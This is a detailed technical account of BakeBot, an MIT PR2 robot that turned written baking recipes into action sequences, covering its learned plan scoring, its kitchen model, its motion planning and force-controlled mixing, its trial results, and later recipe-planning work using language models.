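# Stefanie Tellex and BakeBot: a robot that followed written recipes

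## The BakeBot project and the task it set

BakeBot was a robot that read baking recipes written in ordinary English and baked from them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it in 2011 and 2012 on a PR2, a two-armed wheeled research robot from the company Willow Garage. One of its recipes, for a chocolate biscuit with cereal, contains the sentence "Add sugar and beat to a cream." The software converted this sentence into two steps, pouring the sugar into the mixing bowl and then mixing the contents. To carry them out, the robot had to pick up a bowl of sugar, tip it over the mixing bowl and stir with a spatula bolted to its other hand. The two steps leave out the result that the sentence describes, which is butter and sugar beaten to a cream.

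*Interpreting and Executing Recipes with a Cooking Robot* (2013), by Mario Bollini, Stefanie Tellex, Tyler Thompson, Nicholas Roy and Daniela Rus, presents BakeBot as a first step towards a robot chef that could find recipes online and cook them for people. Much of the detail comes from Bollini's master's thesis, which he submitted in May 2012.

### From a hard-coded recipe to a written one

At first the robot did not read any text. Bollini was a graduate student in mechanical engineering who worked in Rus's Distributed Robotics Lab, part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Following Recipes with a Cooking Robot* (2012), he thanks Rus for encouraging him to continue what had begun as a three-month project.

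In 2011 MIT News reported that Bollini had spent several months programming the PR2 to bake chocolate chip cookies and hoped to have it ready within a month. The recipe was hard-coded, meaning that the programmer had written the steps into the software in advance. In a later version of the story, MIT CSAIL's *BakeBot whips up some cookies*, the cookies are Chocolate Afghans and the robot can bake them. It had taken two months to adjust how the robot mixed flour, sugar and butter, because early test runs had used dry beans to avoid a mess. By August, Gianchandani (2011) had repeated the news in *A Robot That Bakes Cookies*, on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the United States. The robot described in these reports could not yet read recipes.

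BakeBot's ability to read recipes came with Bollini's thesis and the paper. The thesis describes two generations of the baking software. For the fixed-sequence version, Bollini wrote out every step and every response to an error beforehand. It received a ready-made list of baking steps and finished 16 of 27 attempts. The replanning version estimates the state of the kitchen after a failure and plans new motions from there. Bollini joined this version to the language system, and it completed all five of its attempts, which covered two recipes from the internet.

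According to the acknowledgements, Bollini built the robot side. Jenny Barry, a graduate student in another CSAIL group, and Annie Holladay helped him get the PR2 to open the oven, and Barry worked on the controller that lets the arm press with a chosen force and give way on contact. Bollini thanks Tellex "for teaching the PR2 to read" and Thompson, an undergraduate researcher, for help in implementing the recipe processing. The thesis's appendices describe the recipe processing as part of a larger language-understanding framework from the Robust Robotics Group, Roy's group at CSAIL. Bollini published links to the robot code, but in 2012 the group had not released the framework outside MIT, so another laboratory with a PR2 could have obtained only the baking software.

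### Tellex's earlier work on language for robots

Tellex finished her doctorate at MIT in 2010. In an interview published by the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, she says she came to robotics because she was frustrated with statistical language processing, which she felt was not connecting language with the world in a meaningful way. Few people in robotics were thinking about language then. As a postdoctoral researcher she joined Roy and Seth Teller at CSAIL, which had robotic forklifts and wheelchairs to work with, and became technical lead of a project on spatial language. She was a research scientist at CSAIL by January 2013, when Brown CS's *Stefanie Tellex Joins the Department as Assistant Professor* (2013) announced that she would move to Brown University that autumn. She has worked there since, and was promoted to full professor in July 2025, according to Brown CS News'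 *Stefanie Tellex Has Been Promoted To Full Professor* (2025).

The BakeBot paper cites two of her earlier projects as forerunners. In one, described in *Toward Understanding Natural Language Directions* (2010), Kollar, Tellex and colleagues collected 150 sets of route directions that fifteen people had written for one floor of two adjoining office buildings. Their program split each text into clauses such as "go down the hallway" and searched a map for the path that best fitted all the clauses in order, given the objects that a robot had detected along the way. For 60% of the directions, the path ended within 15 metres of the right place. People following the directions on foot succeeded with 85% of them.

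The other project was the forklift. The route program treated a text as a flat chain of clauses, each with one path and one landmark, so it failed on orders like "Put the pallet on the truck", where the verb needs both a thing and a place to put it. *Approaching the Symbol Grounding Problem with Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2011), by Tellex, Kollar and colleagues, described a model that instead followed the grammatical structure of the command. To collect training examples, the team showed online workers videos of a simulated forklift and asked what they would tell an expert operator to make it do the same. The program used these commands, paired with the forklift's actions, to learn which words go with which objects, places and movements. For *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation* (2011), Tellex and her co-authors ran the resulting plans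 in a realistic robot simulator and asked users to judge them.

BakeBot kept the general approach of this work. It learned from examples to score how well a series of actions fit a text, then searched for the series with the best score. The setting was new, as was the requirement that the plan produce something edible.

### What went in and what came out

Bollini defines the problem by its inputs and output. The software receives the plain text of a recipe and a labelled description of the workspace, giving the relative positions of the ingredients and the location of tools such as the oven. The measured ingredients sit in bowls on the table in front of the robot, along with a mixing bowl and a metal pie pan that serves as the cookie sheet. The output is the finished baked good, in its pan in the opened oven. To produce it, the software has to turn the text into an action sequence, an ordered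 list built from five cooking actions (pour, mix, scrape, preheat and bake), which the robot then has to perform.

The person who set the table also had to enter which ingredient was in each bowl. For the Chocolate Afghans, the list was sugar, cocoa, flour and Rice Krispies, counter-clockwise from the bowl at the robot's near right. The robot's laser scanner and cameras detected the bowls as shapes on the table, and the software assigned them names from the list in the same order. If someone had set out the bowls in a different order, the software could not have detected the error, and the robot would have poured in the wrong ingredient.

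Bollini tried using colour to identify ingredients but gave it up in favour of the list. The robot could tell brightly coloured bowls apart by colour, but not flour from sugar, and the method was too sensitive to changes of light in a test room with several large windows. The press stories of 2011, though, describe a robot that recognised most of its ingredients by colour and size.

The researchers assumed that BakeBot would start with the ingredients already measured and set out in bowls, which cooks call *mise en place*. Human cooks work this way too, so the assumption is natural, but it is the project's largest. When the researchers compared BakeBot with a recording of a person making brownies, the assumption eliminated about two thirds of the person's actions.

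People also did several other parts of the baking. The system did not read the ingredients list, so the researchers specified by hand which ingredients and implements each recipe needed. A person preheated the oven. The language system can produce a "preheat" action, but the program moved it from the robot's list to the person's preparations. People put ingredients likely to spill, such as beaten eggs or melted butter, into the mixing bowl before the robot started. These included the butter for the Chocolate Afghans and the eggs, oil and vanilla for the second recipe, "Quick'N Easy Sugar Cookies". With the spatula bolted to its gripper, the robot did not have to pick up and hold a tool, and it needed no map of the room because the two tables never moved.

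When a recipe called for something beyond the five actions, such as chopping walnuts, the robot asked its human partner for help, aloud and on a screen, and continued once the person pressed a key to confirm that the job was done. In *Stefanie Tellex*, a Brown University profile from the time of her appointment, Tellex suggests more generally that a robot that runs into trouble should ask people for help instead of waiting for a technician. BakeBot asked for help only with steps that it could identify as unsupported before it started, and it had no comparable way to ask when a grasp failed halfway through a recipe.

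These assumptions removed most of the quantities and much of the handling from the task. The software still had to get the procedure from the text: which ingredients to combine, when to stop and mix, when to take the dough out of the bowl, and how long to bake it.

### Why recipes, and not directions or conversation

Bollini and colleagues write that recipes are harder to follow than the instructions given to earlier systems, partly because cooking involves a richer set of actions. The route program by Kollar and colleagues, for example, sorted every verb in its directions into "turn left", "turn right" or "go straight", and used "straight" when no keyword matched. This worked because walking through a building changes only where the walker is.

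Cooking actions change the things they are applied to, so what the robot can do at any moment depends on what it has already done. It cannot pour the same sugar twice, mix the contents of an empty bowl, or add the flour after scraping the dough into the pan. Mistakes are also more serious than in route-following. A robot that misreads one clause of a set of directions may still finish within 15 metres of the right door, because a later landmark can correct its course, but a recipe gives no such help to a robot that has left out the butter.

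In other ways a kitchen is an easy place to start. Recipes list their steps in order, kitchen tools and tasks vary little between homes, and people have already arranged the workspace to suit the reach of two arms. The route-direction work was part of a larger plan for rescue robots that would talk with victims and bystanders. Kollar and colleagues point out that such a robot needs speech recognition, dialogue management, an estimate of the situation and planning, and that any of these can fail. BakeBot needed no speech recognition and almost no dialogue management, because a recipe is fully written before the cooking starts.

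### The robots in Munich

The closest earlier work came from Michael Beetz's group at the Technical University of Munich, which had been trying to turn web pages into robot plans. *Understanding and Executing Instructions for Everyday Manipulation Tasks* (Tenorth, Nyga and Beetz, 2010) described a program that translated how-to pages from ehow.com and wikihow.com, sentence by sentence, into formal plans in a robot programming language. The pages covered tasks such as setting a table or boiling an egg. A standard parser worked out the grammar. The program then looked up the possible meanings of each word in WordNet, a dictionary database, and matched them to concepts in Cyc, a large hand-built store of common-sense knowledge.

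The paper's headline figure, up to 80% of instructions correctly translated, comes from the 88 training instructions, with the grammatical analyses and 72 missing links between the two databases supplied by hand. The system correctly translated 48% of the 64 test instructions without any corrections. Tenorth and colleagues counted a translation as correct if it preserved the relevant information in the sentence. No robot carried out the plans. The researchers say this was not yet possible because the web pages left out too much and the robot could not handle objects well enough.

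A year later, in *Robotic Roommates Making Pancakes* (2011), Beetz, Klank and colleagues reported a public experiment in which two robots cooked a pancake by following a seven-step wikiHow page. One, a PR2, fetched a bottle of pancake mix from the refrigerator, and the other poured the mix, waited, flipped the pancake and put it on a plate. The mix was ready-made, and a person added the milk because the robots had no routine for filling a bottle. Beetz and colleagues call the experiment a feasibility study, describe the translation of the page into a plan as semi-automatic, and acknowledge that they coded some of the actions by hand.

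BakeBot covered more of the process of turning a written recipe into food. It started from separate ingredients, and its language component had been trained on a collection of recipes, so the researchers could test it on recipes it had not seen. A user picked a recipe in a browser window, clicked "Infer Plan" and then "Send to Robot". The same software handled both recipes that the PR2 baked. Bollini writes that he knew of no comparable system that covered the whole process. Bollini and colleagues also claim that BakeBot can carry out any baking recipe that needs only pouring, mixing and oven work on premeasured ingredients, though the robot baked only two kinds of cookie.

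The Munich robots could perceive more than BakeBot. They could identify a product by the picture on its packaging and work out from stored knowledge that pancake mix is probably in the refrigerator. While pouring, the cooking robot used the weight of the bottle to judge how much mix to release. After flipping a pancake, it looked to see whether the pancake had landed in the middle of the pan, landed off-centre or stuck to the spatula, and it had a response for each case. BakeBot stirred its batter in a set pattern without checking whether the ingredients had combined.

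## From recipe text to a sequence of actions

BakeBot's software planned the whole recipe before the robot started cooking. It split the text into sentences at the punctuation marks, chose cooking actions for each sentence and joined them into one sequence. It chose the actions by combining its learned score with a model of the kitchen, which determined what the robot could do at each point.

### The kitchen model

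Bollini and colleagues represent the kitchen at any moment as a state, which lists the unused ingredients on the table, the contents of the mixing bowl, cookie sheet and toaster oven, and the oven's temperature. Each of the five cooking actions is available only in certain states.

| Cooking action | What it means | Available when |
|---|---|---|
| pour(ingredient) | add the ingredient to the mixing bowl | the ingredient is still unused |
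| mix() | mix the contents of the mixing bowl | the mixing bowl is not empty |
| scrape() | move the batter from the mixing bowl to the cookie sheet | the mixing bowl is not empty |
| preheat(temperature) | heat the oven to a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit | the oven is empty |
| bake(time) | put the cookie sheet in the oven and open the oven after that many minutes | the oven is empty and the cookie sheet is not |

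Every action produces a new state. Pouring the sugar, for example, removes it from the list of unused ingredients and adds it to the contents of the bowl. With five ingredients on the table and everything else empty, the software can choose among six actions, which are pouring any of the five ingredients or preheating the oven. Once the butter is in the bowl, the software has seven choices, because mixing and scraping become possible and the butter can no longer be poured. More than 250 different three-step plans are possible from the start, even without counting different oven temperatures and baking times separately. The rules exclude impossible plans but allow many foolish ones, such as scraping plain butter onto the sheet and baking it in a cold oven.

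The state records an ingredient's location but not its condition, so it represents butter the same way whether the butter is cold, soft or beaten with sugar. Since a pour uses up an ingredient, the model also cannot add half the sugar now and half later unless a person sets it out in two bowls.

### Scoring a plan against the words

Suppose a recipe consists of sentences d₁ to d_N. The software looks for the series of states S₁ to S_K with the highest total score:

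maximise Σⱼ R(dⱼ, Sₘ … Sₙ)

Here dⱼ is one sentence and Sₘ … Sₙ is the sequence of states assigned to it. R is the reward function, which is high when the actions leading through those states fit the sentence.

R is a log-linear model, a statistical model that adds up weighted pieces of evidence and turns the total into a probability. Bollini and colleagues do not write it out, but the usual form is:

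R(d, S) = exp(w₁f₁(d, S) + w₂f₂(d, S) + …) / Z

Each f is a feature that equals 1 if some fact holds of the sentence and the actions, and 0 otherwise. Each w is a weight learned in training, and Z scales the results into probabilities. BakeBot's features pair a word in the sentence with an action or an ingredient in the sequence. In the paper's example, the feature equals 1 when the sentence contains "Mix" and the sequence contains a pour. This pairing makes sense because "Mix flour and sugar" requires the robot to pour both before it can mix them.

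As an invented example, suppose training has given a weight of 2 to the word "flour" paired with pouring flour, and the same weight to "cocoa" paired with pouring cocoa. For the sentence "Add flour and cocoa", a plan that pours both gets 4 points, and a plan that pours only the flour gets 2. Taking the exponential of these totals makes the complete plan's score, before scaling, e² (about 7.4) times as high.

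The features do not capture word order or grammar, an approach known as a "bag of words", so "Add the flour to the sugar" and "Add the sugar to the flour" get the same scores. BakeBot was simpler in this respect than Tellex's forklift model.

The printed objective also adds probabilities, whereas the usual practice is to multiply them or add their logarithms. This may only be shorthand. If the software did add them, one very poor match would lower a plan's score by at most one point, and good matches elsewhere could make up for it.

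To train the model, the researchers labelled each sentence in a set of recipes with the correct actions. These pairs were the positive examples. For negative examples, the software found action sequences that ended in the wrong state. Gradient descent, a standard algorithm, then adjusted the model's weights in small steps to make the labelled examples as probable as possible.

Defining errors by the final state sensibly avoids penalising either pouring order for "Add flour and cocoa", since both lead to the same state. However, the state, as defined, does not record whether the contents of the bowl have been mixed, so a plan with a missing or misplaced "mix" may never have served as a negative example.

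There are too many possible plans to score them all, so the software used a beam search, which keeps a limited number of the best partial plans, discards the rest and extends the ones it kept. Because it keeps several plans, a later sentence can change how the software interprets an earlier one. The version in Bollini's thesis used a greedy search, which settled on the best actions for one sentence before moving to the next.

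### Afghan Biscuits, line by line

Both accounts include the software's output for "Afghan Biscuits", which appears elsewhere in the thesis as Chocolate Afghans. The ingredients are butter, sugar, flour, cocoa powder and cornflakes. The recipe is in the paper's test set, so the software had not trained on it.

| Sentence | Output in Bollini and colleagues | Output in Bollini's thesis |
|---|---|---|
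| Soften butter. | pour butter; mix | pour butter; mix |
| Add sugar and beat to a cream. | pour sugar; mix | pour sugar; mix |
| Add flour and cocoa. | pour flour; pour cocoa | pour flour; mix |
| Add cornflakes last. | pour cornflakes; mix | pour cornflakes |
| Put spoonfuls on a greased oven tray. | scrape | preheat(350) |
| Bake about 15 minutes at 180°C (350°F). | preheat(350); bake(pan, 20) | mix; scrape; bake(pan, 20) |

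The paper's version is a workable plan for making the biscuits, though it differs from the text in several places. It replaces "soften butter" with pouring and mixing, because none of the five actions changes the condition of an ingredient. Stirring cold butter might soften it a little, but the plan includes no check for this. It also replaces the spoonfuls with a single scrape, so the robot makes one large biscuit. After the cornflakes, the software adds a mixing step that the sentence does not mention. This is a good addition, since the flour and cocoa have not been mixed in either.

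The last line gives the correct temperature but changes the baking time from "about 15 minutes" to 20. Neither account explains this error. The model may have treated each baking time as a separate option to pair with words, and chosen one that was common in its training recipes instead of copying the number from the sentence.

The thesis version leaves out the cocoa, even though the sentence names it. The "Put spoonfuls" line becomes a preheat. The scrape appears one line later, probably because the kitchen model kept the software from planning to bake an empty sheet. At least two lines are clearly wrong for their sentences, but the main fault in the dish is the missing cocoa, since these are chocolate biscuits.

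### The test without the robot

For the full test, Bollini and colleagues collected 60 recipes from the internet for simple dishes such as brownies, meat loaf and peach cobbler. They trained the model on 45 and tested it on the other 15, which contained 92 sentences. The software found exactly the right actions for 49% of the sentences, or about 45. It found the right sequence for 4 of the 15 whole recipes, or 27%. This second figure is rough because there were so few recipes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 52%.

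The software succeeded on four of the 15 test recipes, more than would be expected if each sentence had an independent 49% chance of being right. The recipes averaged just over six sentences, and under that assumption a six-sentence recipe would be entirely right with a probability of 0.49⁶, or about 1.4%. The expected number of successes among 15 recipes would then be about 0.2.

The most likely explanation is that errors came in clusters. Bollini and colleagues report that most failures began with an ingredient left out of one instruction, which made the rest of the sequence wrong. If the four successful recipes were of average length, they accounted for about 25 of the 45 correct sentences, and only about 30% of the sentences in the other eleven recipes were right. Some of the successful recipes may also have been short. Even if errors were independent, a two-sentence recipe would succeed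 24% of the time. The search across sentences could also have helped by correcting a reading that looked best in isolation. Bollini and colleagues do not identify the four recipes, so the relative importance of these explanations is unknown.

For a robot cook, the share of whole recipes interpreted correctly matters more than the share of sentences. If errors were independent, the software would have needed to interpret about 89% of sentences correctly to get half of all six-sentence recipes right.

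More training recipes of the same kind would probably not have been enough. The researchers retrained the model on growing sets, starting with one random recipe and adding five at a time up to 45, and tested each version on the same 15 recipes. Performance rose steeply at first, and then each addition helped less. In his thesis, Bollini reports using 50 recipes, 35 of them for training, and the greedy search, yet gives the same result as the paper, 49% on 92 sentences. Either the paper's ten additional training recipes and better search made no difference to single sentences, which would support the same conclusion, or the paper repeats the earlier figure.

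### Why ingredients went missing

Many of the errors came from sentences that refer to ingredients without naming them. One test recipe has the instruction "Mix with hands – form small balls and flatten on ungreased pan." It refers to every ingredient in the recipe, but the software planned only to pour the sugar and mix. "Sift together the dry ingredients" caused a similar problem.

Word-action features are poorly suited to such phrases. The word "flour" is good evidence for pouring flour in any recipe, but "ingredients" may mean flour and cocoa in one recipe and oats, sugar and salt in another, so training can link it only weakly to each. Interpreting the phrase requires a rule to take everything that is dry and has not yet been used, which a feature that checks for one word and one ingredient cannot express.

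The software already had half of the necessary information, because its state listed the unused ingredients. The system used this list to rule out impossible pours, but the features Bollini and colleagues describe do not use it to interpret words. A feature for "no ingredients left on the table", for example, could have favoured the right plan for the sentence about small balls.

Malmaud, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *Cooking with Semantics*, proposed to use the state in this way. They also chose a log-linear model, but let it fill gaps in a sentence with objects from the current state of the kitchen. They annotated five recipes by hand and found that for 52% of the verbs, the text left out something that a reader could recover from the kitchen. For 36% of the verbs, the missing item was the thing acted on, as in "simmer for 40 minutes". Five recipes are a small sample, and they planned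 a system but did not test one. Still, if the proportion is typical, BakeBot's difficulty with unnamed ingredients came from a common feature of recipe language.

### What the reward measured, and a later use of the idea

In most robotics research, a reward function scores what happens in the world, and the robot acts to get high-scoring outcomes. BakeBot's reward function instead compared a sentence with a planned series of actions. It did not depend on how the biscuits tasted or on anything the robot sensed while it cooked, so spilling the flour would not have changed the plan's score.

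Tellex later co-wrote *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* with eight others (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman et al., 2015). It argues that systems which translate a command directly into actions produce plans tied to one situation. Their system learned from commands paired with demonstrations, and translated each command into a reward function for the task. A separate planner then worked out the actions. They showed that the learned model carried over to new environments and to a robot with a different set of actions.

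Six of the nine authors had already described this approach in *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014), a technical report without Tellex, so the work can't be traced straight back to BakeBot. Tellex continued with the approach afterwards and is the last author on a paper by Williams, Gopalan and colleagues. *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* represents an instruction by the state it should bring about, so that a robot can plan even when its actions have uncertain results. For the sentence about butter and sugar, the robot would be rewarded for producing a bowl of creamed butter, however long the mixing took, whereas BakeBot's kitchen model had no such goal state.

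By 2023, Tellex's group was using large language models for the translation step. Their Lang2LTL system, listed in Brown University's *Publications*, converts navigation commands into temporal logic formulas, which state what must happen and in what order. It needs no language data from the place where the robot will work. A physical robot used it to follow 52 commands in two indoor environments.

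### Recipe interpretation with language models

Language models have largely replaced hand-chosen word features in recipe planning. They are trained on enough text about cooking to fill many of the gaps in recipes that BakeBot could not fill. Takebayashi, Isume and colleagues (2025), in *Cooking Task Planning using LLM and Verified by Graph Network*, gave a language model still images and subtitles from short cooking videos and asked it to plan for a two-armed robot. In a beef bowl recipe, the video skipped chopping the onions. The system found no chopped onions in the kitchen, so it added the step, and the robot made the dish.

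Takebayashi and colleagues checked each action the language model proposed against a record of the kitchen, much as BakeBot's rules determined which actions were available. If an action required a hand that was already full, the program reported the error and the model tried again. With this check, the system produced complete plans for four of five recipes, compared with one for the language model alone. The researchers had first manually corrected some of the model's descriptions of the desired food states, so the test covered only the planning. In the one failure, the system put chopped ingredients in a bowl that it needed later for the seasoning. It could not revise an accepted step, a weakness that BakeBot's beam search was meant to avoid.

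Researchers have also changed how they judge a plan. BakeBot's test required an exact match with the annotators' actions, although cooks can make the same dish in many ways. Nevens, De Haes and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark for Recipe Understanding in Artificial Agents*, provide 30 recipes for pastries, cookies and salads, with 38 cooking actions and a simulated kitchen. They compare the finished dish with the intended one and ignore differences in the steps taken, so a plan isn't penalized for scraping the dough one sentence late.

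Giving partial credit for similar actions creates the opposite problem. *EGO2WORLD* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turned videos of real kitchens into simulated tasks and scored planners on how closely their actions matched the recorded ones and on the final state of the kitchen. A conventional planner with no language model had the best match, 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scored only 0.31 for the final state. An agent with a language model and a memory matched the actions less closely, at 0.77, but had the best final-state score, 0.35.

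A model can read a recipe correctly and still score poorly in a simulated kitchen. *CookBench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial cooking game with 131 dishes and about 120 steps per task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did most of the planning, and people helped the system to move and turn the camera. Average scores by cuisine ranged from 0.32 to 0.75 out of 5, while two human volunteers scored 5 on every dish. For a lemon tart, the model broke the recipe into sensible steps, but it then got stuck in corners and tried to pick up things that were out of reach, and later its planning fell into a loop.

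Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, tested planning without movement or vision. They gave six language models 100 cooking tasks based on wikiHow and Instructables, and ran their plans in a simulator with 77 actions and 262 objects. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced error-free plans for 17% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 for 13%. These figures are not comparable with BakeBot's 27%. The SIMMER tasks needed about 27 actions on average, and a plan failed if the cook left the stove on. The simulator also modeled hands and contamination, which BakeBot's kitchen model did not, so the cook could hold only one object at a time and a plan failed if the cook touched bread after handling raw bacon.

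The result improved greatly when Lu and colleagues told the models to predict the effect of each action and check it for problems before continuing. GPT-5.4 then planned 54% of the tasks without error, and Claude Opus 4.6 planned 52%. For GPT-5.4, keeping track of the state cut the number of impossible actions per plan from 1.75 to 0.69, but had no effect on what they call latent failures, in which every action is possible and the result is still bad. Checking for hazards cut the number of latent failures in half.

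Leaving out an ingredient is a latent failure. In Lu and colleagues' example, a cook can mix and bake a cake without baking powder as usual, but it will not rise. BakeBot's omission of butter and cocoa was the same kind of error, because the robot could still perform every later action. Feedback during cooking may not reveal these errors. When GPT-5.4 received the result of each step from the simulator, impossible actions almost disappeared, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan.

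## Baking on the physical robot

The robot still had to work out how to move for each cooking action the language system produced. To pour the sugar, it had to find the bowl, grasp the rim, carry it past the other bowls without hitting them, and tip it in the right place. BakeBot built each cooking action from motion primitives, small reusable movements such as grasping or lifting a bowl. The replanning version selected these movements while the robot was running.

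### How the robot planned a pour

The replanning version defined each cooking action by its goal, which Bollini wrote as predicates, or true-or-false statements about the world. For pouring, the main conditions were that the ingredient was in the mixing bowl and that the gripper was empty and back at the robot's side.

The software first estimated which predicates were currently true, for example that the sugar bowl was on the table and the gripper was free. It passed these and the goal to Fast-Forward, a general-purpose planning program. Fast-Forward also received each motion primitive's preconditions (what must be true before it starts) and effects (what it makes true). It then searched for a sequence of primitives that led from the current situation to the goal.

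The chain for a bowl of sugar on the table has eight links. Bollini defines the primitives and predicates in separate lists, and the table in this report matches them by their definitions.

| Motion primitive | Movement | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| grab | grasp the ingredient bowl | the gripper is carrying the bowl |
| lift | raise it above everything else on the table | the bowl can move sideways safely |
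| rotate | turn it to one of four standard positions | the bowl is in a known position |
| transit | carry it across the table | the bowl is over the mixing bowl |
| pour | tip it | the ingredient is in the mixing bowl |
| revert | turn it upright again | the bowl is no longer upside down |
| dump | drop it into a bin beside the table | the gripper is free |
| reset arm | bring the arm back to the robot's side | the gripper is reset |

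Fast-Forward needed the "dump" step because the goal requires an empty gripper, and the gripper is not empty while it is holding a bowl. The goal itself does not include a bin. Bollini had originally wanted the robot to put the empty bowl back on the table, but this failed every time in the fixed-sequence version.

The software then filled in the positions and ran the chain. Just before each grasp, the robot scanned the ingredient bowl and the mixing bowl again so that errors from moving its wheels did not build up. It lifted the ingredient bowl to 50 centimetres above the table, high enough to clear all the others. It tipped the bowl in three stages, each steeper than the last, so at least some of the ingredient would already have fallen out if the software could not find a way to move the arm into the steepest position.

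When a primitive failed, the software estimated the predicates again and ran Fast-Forward again to get a new chain, up to a limit that the programmer set. For instance, if the bowl was already over the mixing bowl, the new chain could begin with "pour".

The robot could replan only within a single cooking action and could not change the sequence of actions the language system had set. It could try again to pick up the cocoa, but it could not add cocoa that the language system had left out.

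### Mixing by force

Stirring was harder to plan as a series of exact positions. The robot's estimate of a bowl's radius was off by about a centimetre on average, so a spatula following an exact path could miss the wall of the bowl or press too hard against it. Bollini also considered it infeasible to model how the batter, spatula and bowl would push against one another.

Bollini's solution was a controller that made the arm behave as if a spring connected its hand to a moving target:

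F = −K δx

τ = JᵀF

Here δx is the hand's displacement from the target, K is the stiffness of the spring and F is the force that pulls the hand back. J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that relates small joint movements to movements of the hand. Its transpose converts the force into τ, the torque that each joint motor must supply. The programmer could choose either the spring or a fixed force for each direction. For example, the controller pushed the spatula down into the batter with a slowly increasing force until it reached the bottom of the bowl.

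For circular stirring, the target moved around a circle slightly larger than the bowl. The wall kept the spatula from reaching the target, so the spatula pressed against the wall and slid around the inside of the bowl, without the robot needing to know the bowl's exact size. The farther the target was outside the wall, the harder the spatula pressed. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, for example, a target 4 centimetres outside the wall would produce a force of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water.

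This was Bollini's second design. The first pushed the spatula along the wall with a fixed force, and if a heap of ingredients knocked the spatula out of the bowl, the arm swung around wildly. With the spring, a spatula that slipped out continued around the larger circle, and the software could put it back.

Circular stirring pushed batter into a pile beside the gripper that held the bowl, so the robot reversed direction, stirred straight through the middle and moved its grip to the other side. Before scraping out the bowl, it pushed the spatula down at four points around the rim. Bollini tried to imitate an electric mixer by spinning the robot's wrist, but it was too slow.

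The same controller opened the oven without a detailed model of it. The robot gripped the handle, pulled backwards and pressed down. The spatula was bolted to one gripper, leaving only one hand free, so the robot had to open the oven before driving back to the table for the pan. In Bollini's thesis, the robot leaves the finished cookies in the open oven because the PR2's gripper was not designed for hot objects, but Bollini and colleagues write that the robot takes them out.

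### Knowing when to stop stirring

Mixing was open-loop, meaning the robot did not sense whether it had worked. Batter changes consistency as it combines, so Bollini had hoped to tell from the torques in the arm when it was ready. He recorded the torques during stirring but found no rule relating them to how well the batter was mixed. The PR2 also had no force sensor at the wrist, and its estimates from motor current were noisy and did not account for joint friction.

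The robot therefore over-mixed on purpose. Each mix took 27 minutes on average and consisted of 15 laps around the bowl and six passes of straight stirring, with a change of grip partway through. Bollini considered over-mixing acceptable for most batters, with pancakes as the notable exception. Bollini and colleagues are a little more cautious in their paper, warning that over-mixing can make flour-based baked goods tough.

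The planner's goal for this action included the predicate "mixed". Bollini does not explain how the software decided that the predicate was true, but since nothing measured the batter, it presumably meant only that the robot had finished stirring. If so, replanning could not help with badly mixed batter. The software could use evidence such as an empty gripper to detect a failed grasp, but it had no way to detect dry flour at the bottom of the bowl, so the planner would not have made the robot stir again.

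### The 27 runs of the fixed-sequence version

Most of the testing used the fixed-sequence version, which made Chocolate Afghans without reading the recipe. Of 27 runs, 16 produced baked cookies, taking an average of 142 minutes.

| Step | Times per batch | Average time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the bowls | 1 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Adding an ingredient | 4 | 8 minutes | 32 minutes |
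| Mixing | 2 | 27 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Scraping into the pan | 1 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Putting the pan in the oven | 1 | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |

These steps add up to 122 minutes. The other 20 minutes were probably baking time, although Bollini does not say so. People also needed about half an hour beforehand to dress the robot in hospital gowns and plastic sheeting to protect it from spills.

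Some of the 16 successful runs involved human help. Bollini and colleagues corrected minor faults and let the run continue, for example when the robot's fingers slipped off the oven door or the motion-planning software needed a restart. They ended a run if the whole system needed restarting or someone had to write new code. These failures included spilling an ingredient and scraping the batter onto the table or floor. Without human help, the robot would probably have succeeded in fewer than 16 of the 27 runs.

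### What went wrong

Failures clustered around pouring the third and fourth ingredients, and Bollini traced them to the PR2's motion-planning software. Sometimes the program froze, or the part that moved the arm did not return control when it finished. Sometimes the map of obstacles became corrupted, so the software treated the arm as already touching something and could not plan any movement. In other cases it found no path to the required position. After a restart, the robot could nearly always carry out the same pour, which suggests that the pour was possible and the software was at fault.

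Food in the bowls also caused grasping errors. The software chose where to grasp by looking for shapes that stood out, and twice during testing it picked the ball of batter in the middle of the mixing bowl instead of the rim. Bollini and colleagues describe a similar problem in which the robot reached for a tall heap of flour in an ingredient bowl.

Some failures came from the software. The baking program was written in Python, which does not check variable names before a program runs, so the robot could work for an hour or more and then crash because of a mistake in the code for a later step. Bollini added points from which the program could resume, so he did not have to start each test from the beginning. He also found that few parts of the PR2's software could detect that another part had crashed, so a frozen motion planner could make the whole run fail.

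### How small risks added up

Bollini had tested each subsystem more than 100 times before running complete trials. This was not enough, because a batch of cookies required many successes in a row. The table of times lists nine subtasks per batch. If each had the same chance p of success and they failed independently, then:

p⁹ = 16/27

p ≈ 0.94

A robot that succeeds at 94% of its subtasks would finish only six batches in ten. To finish nine in ten, it would need to succeed at almost 99% of its subtasks.

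The individual movements had to be more reliable still. By a rough count from Bollini's lists, a batch takes about 80 motion primitives, so a success rate of 16 in 27 implies each one worked about 99.3% of the time. That figure assumes failures were spread evenly across the movements, but pouring caused many of them. Fixing the motion planner would probably have helped more than making every movement slightly better.

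### Whether replanning made the robot more reliable

The replanning version started from recipe text and succeeded in all five runs that Bollini reports, three of Chocolate Afghans and two of sugar cookies. Bollini and colleagues describe four runs, two of each recipe, which were probably among those five.

Five runs are too few to establish that the replanning version, which succeeded in all five, was more reliable than the old one, which succeeded in 16 of 27. If it had been only as reliable as the old version, the probability of five successes in a row would still have been (16/27)⁵, or about 7%. For four in a row, it would have been about 12%.

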